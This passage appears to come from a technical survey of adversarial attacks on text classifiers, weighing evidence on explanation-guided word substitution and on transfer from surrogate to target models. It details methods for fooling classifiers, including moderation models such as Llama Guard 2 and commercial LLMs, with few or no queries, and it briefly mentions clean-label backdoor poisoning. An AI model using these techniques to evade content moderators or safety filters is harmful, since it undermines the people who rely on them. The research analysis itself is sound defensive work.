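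The rules of the experiment probably made the ranking matter more than it otherwise would. The attack can change at most 10% of the words, which allows only one change in an average MR review, and LimeAttack keeps its earlier substitutions, so a poor first choice can use up the whole allowance. In the earlier comparison between LIME and deletion, the attack could change 16% or 17% of the words on average and recover from a bad start. The two experiments therefore differ in their limits and in what the attacker sees, and this one compares LIME with random choice rather than deletion. Explanations may well help more when only labels are visible, but these results don't isolate that effect.

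### Are more explainable classifiers easier to attack?

Kumbam and colleagues make a broader claim. They argue that a hate-speech classifier whose decisions are easier to explain is also easier to fool, because the attacker can see which few words to change. To test this, they define a "degree of explainability". If $s_i$ is the LIME score of word $i$, $n$ the number of words and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores in the sentence, then

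$$\text{degree of explainability} = \frac{\text{number of words with } s_i > \sigma}{n}$$

Kumbam and colleagues read a high degree of explainability as a sign that a few words with large scores drive the decision, but the formula as written gives a low value in that case. Suppose one word in a ten-word post has a score of 0.50 and the other nine have 0.01. The standard deviation is about 0.15, only one word exceeds it, and the degree of explainability is 0.1. If all ten words instead score between 0.04 and 0.05, the standard deviation is well below 0.04, every word exceeds it, and the result is 1, the highest possible value. For one altered post, Kumbam and colleagues report LIME scores of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05, which also give a value of 1, yet they comment that none of these words contributes much to the decision.

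Their results fit their hypothesis only under their own interpretation of the measure. The CNN had a high degree of explainability and was the easiest to attack, DistilBERT had a low degree and was the hardest, and the LSTM's robustness was between the two. But if the software follows the printed formula, the CNN's scores were spread more evenly over the words than DistilBERT's, which undermines the argument that concentrated scores make a model vulnerable.

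Three models are also too few to establish a trade-off, because even a perfect inverse ordering would occur by chance one time in six. DistilBERT differs from the other two in architecture and pretraining, and was the most accurate on both datasets. Kumbam and colleagues credit its robustness partly to its attention mechanism and pretraining. Zhu and colleagues found the same order without considering explainability, with LimeAttack succeeding on 49.9% of MR reviews against a CNN, 47.6% against an LSTM and 29.2% against BERT. A better test would keep the architecture fixed and train several versions that differ in how much they rely on a few words.

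Kumbam and colleagues also define a combined measure, "attack resilience", as robustness divided by degree of explainability. This makes the conclusion circular, because if two models are equally robust, the one with the lower degree of explainability has the higher resilience by definition.

The texts were also short, because Kumbam and colleagues say their attack software could handle only sentences under 100 characters, which excluded many of the posts. Sentences that short have perhaps 15 to 20 words, and at that length single deletions work well and an explanation adds least.

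It is also doubtful that LIME guided the attack at all. Kumbam and colleagues used TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, and state that it uses LIME's explanations to choose which words to replace. But the inputs they list are the text, its label, the model and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into units), and none of these contains LIME scores. For attacks that rank words, TextAttack's source code computes its own ranking. By default, it replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word marker, which is nearly the same as deleting the word, and records the effect on the score. Unless Kumbam and colleagues modified the library, they used LIME to describe the models and ordinary word substitution to attack them.

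### Would withholding explanations protect a model?

Withholding explanations does little to stop an attacker with enough queries, who can compute them anyway. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, computed SHAP scores for GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, entirely through its public interface. They asked the model to classify a text by returning a single digit, altered parts of the text, and obtained the probability of each digit from the log probabilities that the interface returned.

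An attacker doesn't have to compute a new explanation for each text. Gniewkowski and colleagues ranked words once, using 100 news stories from AG News, and applied the averaged ranking to 6,840 others. Replacing words with synonyms made GPT-4o-mini's correct answer wrong on 7.65% of those stories, compared with 11% of the 100 stories used for the ranking. Both rates are low, perhaps because the altered text had to be at least 95% similar to the original.

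They also used the scores to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, by subtracting a word's score for the wanted class from its score for the current one. In a story about school funding, "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, and the difference of 0.04 was the largest in the text. Replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed the model's answer to business. This advantage isn't specific to SHAP, because deleting a word can give the same kind of difference. One query without "state" can return the probabilities of both classes.

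A published explanation saves the attacker queries, though often not many. TextFooler used only about 19% of its queries against BERT to rank words on IMDB, and about 12% on MR, so an attacker who took the ranking from an explanation would still need most of the queries.

Saving queries matters much more if the service caps their total number. With 100 queries and a 215-word review, an attacker can't finish ranking the words, either by deletion or with LimeAttack. If the operator publishes the ranking, the attacker can use all 100 queries to test replacements. Withholding explanations should therefore protect a model best when texts are long and the cap is strict. Limiting only the query rate protects it much less, because at HuggingFace's 200 calls a minute, TextFooler's 1,134 queries per IMDB review take under six minutes.

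Hiding the probabilities means an attack needs more queries, but it doesn't necessarily make the attack less successful. When Zhu and colleagues set no query limit, TextFooler, which uses probabilities, succeeded against BERT on 46.5% of MR reviews with an average of 51 queries. LimeAttack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 47.6% with 821 queries. LimeAttack also searches more widely, which explains part of the difference in both success and queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the probabilities. With a cap of 100 queries, LimeAttack's success rate fell to 29.2%. Returning only labels seems to help mainly when queries are also capped.

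Publishing numerical explanations can undo even that protection. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on an empty baseline, so an attacker who swaps a word and resubmits the text can add up the new scores to see whether the hidden probability has fallen. This works only if the operator computes SHAP from the probabilities and publishes a number for every word. Highlighting the three most important words without numbers would still show the attacker which words to replace first, but it would give much less information about whether a replacement was helping.

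Attackers can also target the explanations themselves. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (2025) presents AdvChar, an attack on classifiers that come with a LIME, SHAP or gradient-based explanation. It changes the prediction while keeping the explanation similar, so a moderator who checks the highlighted words may not notice anything wrong. Its success rate reached 79% on AG News, against the CANINE classifier with LIME explanations. Hiding the explanations from users might not prevent this kind of attack if moderators still relied on them, because an attacker with enough queries could compute similar explanations and check that they hadn't changed much.

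## How often does a text altered to fool one classifier also fool another?

A cap on queries doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the altered text on a surrogate model and sends only the result to the target. The attack's success depends largely on how similar the two models are. In the first systematic study of synonym swaps, which trained all the classifiers on the same news stories, between 17% and 45% of the texts that fooled one kind of model also fooled another model. Texts made on older networks were least likely to fool BERT-type encoders.

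### Measuring transfer

Let $A_s$ be the set of altered texts that fool a surrogate model $s$. The transfer rate from $s$ to a target model $t$ is

$$r(s,t) = \frac{|\{x' \in A_s : t(x') \neq y\}|}{|A_s|}$$

where $x'$ is an altered text and $y$ its correct label. If 500 altered texts fool $s$ and $t$ misclassifies 200 of them, the rate is 40%.

That figure includes mistakes $t$ would have made without the attack. Suppose $t$ misclassified 60 of the 500 original texts and still misclassifies 50 of those after the change. The attack then turned 150 of the 440 right answers into wrong ones, so the corrected rate is 34%.

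The size of this correction depends on the target. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had large language models rewrite harmful texts and tested the rewrites on other classifiers. One classifier recognised every unaltered toxic comment, so its transfer rate needs no correction. Another recognised only 90% of unaltered spam, so up to ten percentage points of its raw transfer rate could come from spam it already missed.

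A second correction accounts for targets that are easy to fool with texts made on any model. It compares the transfer rate with the base rate of the target $t$, which is how often texts altered to attack one copy of $t$ fool a second copy that differs only in its random starting weights. For example, if model A has a base rate of 80% and model B has one of 45%, and texts made on model C fool A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, then C's weaknesses are closer to B's. Although C's texts fool A more often, their success rate is 20 points below A's base rate and only 5 points below B's.

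This second correction is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features two models must share for an attack to transfer. An attacker doesn't need it, because fooling A 60% of the time is better than fooling B 40% of the time.

### Sixty-three classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers on each of two datasets, MR film reviews and AG News stories. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs, which read the text in both directions) of various depths. Some of these took whole words as input, with one of four kinds of word vector. Some took single characters, and others took both words and characters, with vectors from ELMo, an early pretrained language model. The other three classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

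Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with two methods, both of which took synonyms from WordNet. PWWS ranks words by how much the prediction depends on each one, weighted by how much damage its best synonym does. The other method, a genetic search, keeps a population of altered texts, combines the swaps from pairs of promising ones and adds random new swaps. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes this procedure step by step. For each source model, Yuan and colleagues then picked 500 texts at random from those that had fooled it and ran them through the other models. Neither method uses LIME or SHAP, so the results suggest what to expect from explanation-guided attacks but don't measure them.

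These are the average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News. The BERT row and column cover all three BERT-type models:

| Made on | Tested on LSTM | Tested on BiLSTM | Tested on CNN | Tested on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Altered texts transfer best between models of the same family, and transfer between families depends on the direction. Texts made to fool LSTMs also fool BERT-type models 19% of the time, while texts made to fool BERT-type models fool LSTMs nearly twice as often. Texts made to fool one BERT-type model fool other BERT-type models 39.6% of the time, so an attacker who suspects that the target is a BERT-type model would do better with a BERT-type surrogate than with an LSTM.

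Yuan and colleagues don't mention removing texts that the target already misclassified before the attack, so these rates are probably a little high. In *SEP-Attack*, BERT misclassifies 7% of unaltered AG News stories and an LSTM 10%. If the same error rates held for these 500 texts, and the attack corrected none of those errors, the rate from LSTMs to BERT-type models would fall from 19% to roughly 13%. The reverse rate would fall from 36% to about 29%, which is still much higher.

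To find out why attacks transfer, Yuan and colleagues looked at how much each word mattered to different models in a headline that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings". Most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT-type models spread their reliance over more words. Swapping a few keywords therefore hurts every model that depends on them, but affects BERT-type models much less.

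The reverse direction may have a simpler explanation: a text has to change more to fool BERT. Zhu and colleagues' attacks changed a larger share of the words against BERT than against a CNN or an LSTM. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Among successful texts with one to three changed words, attacks on a BiLSTM produced the most, followed by attacks on BERT and then RoBERTa. With four or more changes, the order reversed. A text with that many changes has more chances to alter something a weaker model relies on. If this is right, the stronger model is the better all-round surrogate. The table roughly supports this, since texts altered to fool BERT-type models also fool LSTMs slightly more often than texts altered to fool CNNs do.

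### What two models need to have in common

To find out which features matter most, Yuan and colleagues varied one at a time and measured how far the transfer rate fell below the target's base rate. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Feature that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
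| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into units, ranks first in every column, and depth ranks last. The order is the same for both attacks, but the gaps are four to eleven times smaller for the genetic attack. Its texts may transfer almost as well between different models as between copies, or they may transfer poorly even between copies. The gaps alone can't show which explanation is right.

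The headline example suggests why tokenisation matters so much. In most of the word-based models, replacing "Storage" with "entrepot", "storehouse" or "warehousing" had exactly the same effect whichever word was used. In one model, each swap lowered the log-probability of the correct label by 4.14. These models probably didn't have the replacement words in their vocabulary and treated each one as the same unknown word. A rare synonym then works like a deletion on any model with a similar vocabulary. A model that processes characters or pieces of words still gets some information from "warehousing", so the same swap affects it differently.

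The rates for character-based models fit this account. AG News texts altered with PWWS to fool character-based models fooled word-based models only 23% to 26% of the time. Those altered to fool word-based models fooled character-based models about 22% of the time and other word-based models 39% to 50% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues' claim that texts transfer consistently better within a type than between types holds for architectures but not for word vectors. Texts made on models with pretrained GloVe vectors fooled models with randomly initialised vectors 48.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for texts made on other models with random vectors. So the most similar model isn't always the best surrogate, at least when the remaining differences are small.

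### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's type can hedge by attacking several surrogates together. Yuan and colleagues averaged the members' raw scores for each class and looked for word swaps that fooled the average. To choose the members, they used a second genetic search, this time over sets of models instead of texts. It looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \; \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t} \; \min_{a} \; r(s,t,a)$$

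where $T$ is the pool of models and $r(s,t,a)$ the transfer rate under attack $a$. For each target, only the member whose texts transfer best counts, judged by its weaker attack. Two members that fool the same targets therefore add little to each other, and the search favours variety. It is also cheap, because it needs only the table of pairwise rates and no new attacks.

Texts made on the resulting ensembles transferred better than texts made on single models, and sometimes beat the average base rate. The gains shrank once an ensemble had more than six members. In most cases the search also did better than a senior researcher who picked models by hand, especially for small ensembles. This comparison somewhat favours the search, because the models used to test an ensemble had also been used to select it. All four six-member ensembles found by the search, one for each combination of dataset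 and attack, included RoBERTa alongside older networks.

Yuan and colleagues then removed the need to run an attack on each text. They went through the training set, tried every WordNet synonym for every word, and recorded how far each swap moved a six-model ensemble away from the correct label. Averaging the results for each pair of words gave a ranked list of rules, such as "in a positive review, replace 'brilliant' with 'brainy'". The attacker applies the highest-ranked rules that fit a new text, up to a limit of 30% of its words, without querying the target at all. Success rates were:

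| Dataset and target | Rules, no queries | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News the rules matched PWWS, which used about 176 queries per story. But the 30% limit is generous. It allows about 13 word swaps in an average AG News story, and that many may change the text's meaning as well as the model's prediction.

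Much of the transfer comes from quirks of the training data that the models share. For example, "flaws" and "flaw" mean the same thing, but in the MR training reviews "flaws" happened to go with positive labels and "flaw" with negative ones. Swapping one for the other pushes any model that has learned this chance association towards the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues also built rules from such word-label statistics alone, without any neural network, and these still succeeded on 39.6% of AG News stories and 79.0% of MR reviews across the 63 models.

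An attacker rarely has the target's training data, so the rates in this study may be optimistic. Yuan and colleagues also tested their method on models outside the pool, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler did with about 24 queries per text. But those rules also came from a standard public dataset for the task, so the test shows that they work on unfamiliar architectures but provides little evidence about unfamiliar data.

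### Newer attacks and newer targets

The studies since then use stronger attacks and newer targets, but none of those discussed here repeats the pairwise design on current models. Kwon and Lee (2022), in *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, ran TextFooler against several surrogates at once. *SEP-Attack* retested their method and Yuan and colleagues' rules, and added a new attack that works in three steps:

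1. It gives its four surrogates several different sets of weights, chosen to be as varied as possible, since the attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the target.
2. For each set, it ranks words by deletion and swaps them until the text has changed by 20%, then restores the least useful swaps until the change is within 15%. This makes up for some of the mistakes in the ranking.
3. It scores each candidate by how badly the surrogates do on slight variations of it, on the theory that a text that fools them only in one exact wording is unlikely to fool anything else, and sends the ten best to the target.

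The surrogates for the results below were ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. Each cell gives the success rate on AG News, then on Yelp reviews:

| Target | Kwon and Lee | Replacement rules | *SEP-Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.7% / 27.5% | 22.4% / 42.7% | 58.8% / 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3% / 9.1% | 18.8% / 12.2% | 38.7% / 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% / 16.8% | 20.4% / 22.3% | 41.6% / 72.9% |
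| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% / 16.3% | 15.6% / 14.5% | 32.3% / 64.4% |

The last column isn't a transfer rate, because an attack counts as a success if any of its ten texts fools the target. If each text had an independent 10% chance, at least one of the ten would work 65% of the time. The real texts resemble one another, so having ten tries helps less than that, but these figures still can't be compared with the 19% or 40% in Yuan and colleagues' table. The weighting and selection steps account for little of the lead. Against BERT on AG News, random weights gave 57.3% and leaving out the selection step gave 58.4%, compared with 58.8% for the full method.

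The success rates do include the first correction, since they cover only texts that the target classified correctly before the attack. This matters for the language models because Mistral-7B misclassified a quarter of the unaltered AG News stories, and a raw rate would have counted most of those as successes.

With the replacement rules and the new attack, all three language models were harder to fool than BERT, which is closely related to two of the surrogates. We would expect this from the older results, though with Kwon and Lee's method the difference disappears on AG News. All three language models are also much less capable than those of 2026.

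*SEP-Attack* also gives some evidence about targets whose training data is unknown. On 100 Yelp reviews, its attack fooled Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service 64.1% of the time and Google Cloud's 75.3%. The replacement rules fooled them only 9.8% and 18.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for BERT on the same dataset. Rules that exploit chance patterns in one training set should work much less well against a service trained on another, though the services may also use quite different models.

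Two studies of other kinds of attack also find better transfer within a model family. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) studies attackers who tamper with training data. It finds that BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are good surrogates for one another, while LSTMs are generally poorer surrogates for all three. In *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media* (2026), He, Tang and Chen had a language model rewrite whole posts until a classifier misjudged the author's stance on a topic. Rewrites made to fool BERT or RoBERTa transferred well between the two, but less well to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that classified the posts from a plain prompt.

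A transfer rate can be low because the target already misclassified many of the texts before the attack, not because it is robust. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used gradients to alter posts until they fooled BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers, then tested them on Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta built to flag unsafe text. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% transferred. But Llama Guard recognised just 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before any attack, because its categories don't cover ordinary rudeness, so there were few correct answers on toxic comments for the attack to change. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups that fits Llama Guard's hate category better, the rate was 8% to 15% overall and 31% to 42% for toxic statements.

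In He and colleagues' study, Gemini resisted texts altered to fool other models, but it was still easy to fool when the attacker could query it. When they aimed the rewriting at Gemini directly, using its confidence as feedback, the attack succeeded on 77% of the tweets that Gemini had classified correctly, compared with 67% for RoBERTa and 56% for BERT. On the other two datasets, Gemini was the hardest of the three to fool, but the attack still succeeded on 66% and 74% of posts.

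## Do explanation-guided attacks carry over to other architectures?

Explanation-guided attacks carry over to some extent between closely related models. Bayer and colleagues altered film-review sentences until they fooled DistilBERT, then gave the altered sentences to other models. BERT misclassified 66% of them and RoBERTa 38%. But all these models had learned from the same data, and the test didn't include ordinary word substitution for comparison, so it can't show whether using explanations made the sentences transfer better. For more distant architectures, the evidence concerns word rankings rather than altered sentences. A ranking learned by a different kind of network from different data still works against BERT, but the attack has to change more words.

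### Texts, rankings and methods

An attacker who moves from one model to another can take along a finished text, a ranking of its words, or only the method.

Yuan and colleagues' transfer rates are for finished texts, which the attacker prepares entirely on a surrogate. An attacker can also transfer only the word ranking, using the surrogate to learn which words to change but still testing the replacements on the target. This saves the queries needed for ranking. An attacker who reuses only the method has to run LIME or SHAP again on the new model, with all the queries that requires. That isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the attacker uses nothing learned from the old model.

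LimeAttack succeeded against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, but Zhu and colleagues ran it separately on each model, so these results don't show whether a text that fools one model also fools the others. Their abstract calls the texts "highly transferable", yet neither the abstract nor the list of contributions gives a transfer rate.

There is some reason to doubt the claim. LimeAttack stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts may be barely across the surrogate's decision boundary, and a slightly different model could still classify them correctly. An attacker who wanted the text to transfer would probably do better to keep changing words after the first success, although this would alter the meaning somewhat.

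### Explaining a model's mistakes

Most explanation-guided attacks explain the text they are about to change. XAI-Attack, Bayer and colleagues' method, explains the model's mistakes and uses the words it finds there on other texts:

1. The attacker runs the model on labelled texts, preferably ones from outside its training data, and picks out those it gets wrong.
2. For each mistake, LIME or SHAP finds the word that most strongly supports the wrong label.
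3. An optional filter removes words that may genuinely indicate a class. The filter used in the transfer test drops a word if it also explains more than 1% of a class's texts that the model got right.
4. The attacker puts each remaining word in front of texts that the model classifies correctly, and keeps the altered texts whose label changes.

In SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, this procedure found the word "strain". It occurs in 70 negative training examples and 36 positive ones, and DistilBERT had learned to treat it as a sign of a bad review. Adding "strain" to the front of positive texts changed the model's answer on 1,511 of them. On another task, adding just the letter "q" changed an answer.

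This design gives the texts a fair chance of transferring. A LIME explanation describes one model, but the mistake it reveals may come from the training data, and another model trained on that data may have learned the same chance association. Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules also exploited chance associations, such as the one between "flaws" and positive reviews.

However, some words the attack finds are not quirks. "Enjoy" passed the filter, although it occurs in 512 positive training examples and only 98 negative ones. Any reasonable sentiment classifier will lean towards "positive" when a text contains this word. If several models misclassify a text with "enjoy" in front, they may share a sensible association that is misleading for that text.

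### From DistilBERT to BERT and RoBERTa

For the transfer test, Bayer and colleagues used LIME and the filter to alter texts until they fooled one DistilBERT model. They then tested the texts on a second DistilBERT, a BERT and a RoBERTa, all with the same training data. The paper gives each model's accuracy on the altered texts, and subtracting it from 100% gives the share that fooled the model:

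| Task | Second DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.6% | 65.8% | 38.2% |
| QQP | 67.0% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| QNLI | 61.4% | 39.1% | 30.4% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 73.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| MNLI, new genres | 72.9% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| RTE | 38.6% | 31.2% | 57.1% |

QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, and QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. MNLI and RTE are natural language inference tasks.

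On most tasks, the texts transferred best to the second DistilBERT, less well to BERT and least well to RoBERTa. This makes sense, because DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and the two split words into pieces in the same way. RoBERTa splits them differently, and differences in tokenisation hurt transfer most in Yuan and colleagues' study. But RoBERTa also had far more pretraining than BERT, which may have made it less dependent on single words, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

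The RTE row is one of two unreliable parts of the table. RTE has only two classes, and a DistilBERT trained on it gets 59% of unaltered texts right. The second DistilBERT got 61% of the altered texts right, so the inserted words did not noticeably lower its accuracy. RoBERTa got 43% right, which is worse than guessing, but a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same label could easily score that.

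The other doubtful figure is RoBERTa's 62.0% on the familiar genres of MNLI, which is identical to the figure printed for BERT. The two MNLI rows differ by little more than a point at most for BERT and DistilBERT but by 23 points for RoBERTa, so someone may have copied BERT's figure into the wrong column. Excluding these doubtful figures, the texts fooled BERT 39% to 66% of the time and RoBERTa 23% to 39%.

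These rates also include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Bayer and colleagues give unaltered accuracy only for DistilBERT, which gets about 90% of SST-2 and QQP right. If RoBERTa did equally well, and the inserted words corrected none of its mistakes, excluding the texts it already got wrong would lower its rate from 38% to about 32% on SST-2 and from 23.5% to about 15% on QQP.

A model can also be counted as fooled when its answer is right, because an inserted word sometimes changes the correct label. Two annotators labelled samples of the altered texts. On QQP, they gave the recorded label 73% of the time and RoBERTa gave it 77%, so there is no sign that the altered texts misled RoBERTa more than they misled people. On SST-2, the annotators gave the recorded label 75% of the time, RoBERTa 62% and BERT only 34%, so BERT's weakness there is real.

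As a control, Bayer and colleagues could have put random words in front of the same texts and counted how often the three models' predictions changed. Any odd word at the start of a text may change a prediction, so without this control we can't tell how much of the effect comes from using LIME to choose the word. They could also have run TextFooler on the same DistilBERT and tested its texts on the same targets, to see whether XAI-Attack's texts transfer unusually well.

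The number of texts may also make the transfer rates seem more reliable than they are. If one inserted word, such as "strain", accounts for hundreds of the altered texts, a target model that happens to respond to "strain" as DistilBERT does will misclassify many of them. Transfer rates for each inserted word would show whether the result depends on only a few words.

The evidence is too narrow to support Bayer and colleagues' conclusion that XAI-Attack can find dataset biases that all transformer models adopt, since all three targets are BERT-type encoders of moderate size. They don't test CNNs or LSTMs, and they leave larger models such as GPT-3 to future work.

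### Twelve versions of one sentence

Chiramal and Soh designed their attack to transfer between BERT-type models. It uses LIME to find the most important words, replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, and tries the resulting texts on several surrogate models. The attack then sends the target model any text that fools at least half of the surrogates.

Most of their evidence comes from one text: "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." They replaced "Poor" in 12 ways. Of the 12 versions, 11 fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel (a transformer that compresses the text as it passes through the layers), one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT.

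They attribute transfer to attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to one another. But DistilBERT also uses attention, and none of the 12 versions fooled it. Yuan and colleagues also found plenty of transfer between CNNs and LSTMs. Shared attention may help, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer.

The sentence is also an odd choice because it is about a company's finances, whereas Chiramal and Soh say they tested their framework on IMDB film reviews. One version in their appendix only changes "Poor" to "poor", and even that fooled one of the models. The models' answers on this sentence seem to have been easy to change from the start, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would transfer on ordinary reviews.

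They also ran a test on models that had supposedly played no part in choosing the text. The surrogates were BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, another model of the same general type. The version with "short stability" fooled BERT and ELECTRA, so it passed the vote. It then changed the answers of all three targets from negative to positive:

| Target | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.4% |
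| Funnel | 67.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 50.2% |

Fooling all three targets is limited evidence of transfer, because RoBERTa and Funnel had already appeared in the test of the 12 versions. The only version that fooled RoBERTa in that test did so with 91% confidence, so it was almost certainly "short". The appendix also reports that "short" fooled four surrogates. Only three models served as surrogates in the later test, and one of them, DistilBERT, wasn't fooled, so the four must include some of the supposedly unseen targets. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, is the only target that doesn't appear in the earlier results, and the attack changed its prediction by a margin of a fifth of a percentage point.

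The same figures roughly indicate how well the vote predicts transfer. The paper shows three versions that fooled two of the three surrogates: "short", "hapless" and "inadequate". If only one of the 12 versions fooled RoBERTa and that one was "short", the other two failed against it. One success in three is better than one in 12, so the vote may well help, but a single sentence can't establish by how much. Even ELECTRA gave these three versions only a 50.3% to 52.7% probability of being positive, so a slightly different copy of ELECTRA might not have been fooled by any of them.

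### Reusing a word ranking

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, tried to save an attacker the cost of ranking words on the target. Their attack learns which words matter from a different set of texts, then applies that knowledge to the texts it wants to alter:

1. The attacker collects labelled texts from a similar domain, for instance Yelp business reviews when the target classifies film reviews.
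2. The attacker trains two networks together on these texts. A selector picks $k$ words from each text, and a classifier has to predict the label from those words alone.
3. The attacker discards the classifier, runs the selector on the text to be altered, and ranks the words by the scores the selector gives them.
4. The attacker replaces words in that order as TextFooler does, querying the target with each candidate text.

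If $X_S$ stands for the selected words and $Y$ for the label, the selector tries to maximise the mutual information

$$I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$$

Here $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the text, and $H(Y \mid X_S)$ the uncertainty that remains after seeing the selected words. Good words leave little doubt about the label. Computing this quantity directly is infeasible, so Hossam and colleagues train the networks on an approximation.

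In their account, $Y$ is the label in the dataset, not the output of the target or any other finished model. The ranking therefore shows which words usually signal a positive or negative review, whereas LIME's ranking shows which words one particular model relies on. The ranking is useful only if the target relies on roughly the words that signal a review's sentiment, which a well-trained classifier generally should.

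Hossam and colleagues compared the attack with TextFooler. These are the results for IMDB and for MR, the set of short film reviews. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure, then Explain2Attack's:

| Target and dataset | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 11.88% / 11.32% | 980.5 / 873.5 | 18.7 / 22.0 |
| CNN, IMDB | 0.60% / 0.61% | 444.0 / 404.5 | 5.8 / 9.1 |
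| LSTM, IMDB | 0.04% / 0.06% | 500.2 / 440.5 | 7.6 / 11.3 |
| BERT, MR | 13.59% / 13.34% | 181.6 / 184.1 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
| CNN, MR | 1.50% / 1.31% | 112.8 / 108.7 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| LSTM, MR | 2.06% / 2.27% | 117.5 / 114.2 | 2.5 / 2.9 |

The two attacks are about equally successful, and Explain2Attack usually needs fewer queries. But it changes more words in every row (57% more against the CNN on IMDB), so its word ranking is worse than the one TextFooler gets from the target model.

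The poorer ranking also cancels much of the saving in queries. TextFooler uses about 215 queries to rank the words in an average IMDB review, and Explain2Attack avoids these. If the two rankings were equally good, Explain2Attack would need about 215 fewer queries for the whole attack. Against BERT it needed only 107 fewer, so about half the saving went on extra attempts at replacing words. Against the CNN it needed 40 fewer. On MR, where ranking takes only about 20 queries per review, Explain2Attack used slightly more queries than TextFooler against BERT.

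Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word. On this measure, for BERT on IMDB, Explain2Attack looks much better, with 39.7 against 52.5. But an attack can lower this figure by changing more words. If Explain2Attack had used the same number of queries and changed only 18.7 words, as TextFooler did, its figure would have risen to 46.7, even though changing fewer words would have made it a better attack.

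The loss was smaller against BERT than against the CNN or the LSTM. This is surprising because the selector is itself a convolutional network, so we might expect its ranking to suit the CNN best. Perhaps the CNN's decision depends on a few specific words that rank high in its own deletion scores but not in a general ranking. BERT relies on more words, as Yuan and colleagues saw in their headline example, so the exact ranking may matter less.

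The results are somewhat biased in favour of Explain2Attack, because the paper reports only the best source of training texts for each target. Yelp reviews worked best for attacking BERT on IMDB, and Amazon film reviews for attacking it on MR. An attacker wouldn't know this in advance and would have to use queries to find out. All the sources were collections of reviews labelled positive or negative, so the results don't cover tasks such as classifying news topics or detecting hate speech, where a suitable substitute dataset might be harder to find.

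The comparison also needs a baseline attack that changes words in random order. Both attacks in the comparison fool the CNN and the LSTM on nearly every review, so their equal success rates are weak evidence that the ranking carried over. The number of words changed is better evidence, but only when compared with that baseline. For BERT on IMDB, the selector's 22 words would be very good if a random order needed 40, but the selector would hardly be worth training if a random order needed 24.

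Hossam and colleagues found that changing the substitute network's architecture affected the attack's success, but they did not report by how much. They also did not establish when and why attacks transfer well between a substitute and a target.

### Do different models rely on the same words?

A word ranking from one model helps attack another only if the two models rely on similar words. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* offers some indirect evidence on whether they do. Its attack, TextExplanationFooler, changes a text's explanation without changing its predicted label. It masks each word in turn to measure how much the explanation changes. Then, starting with the most influential word, it replaces words with the synonyms that change the explanation most. The explanations came from two gradient-based methods and the models' attention weights, not from LIME or SHAP.

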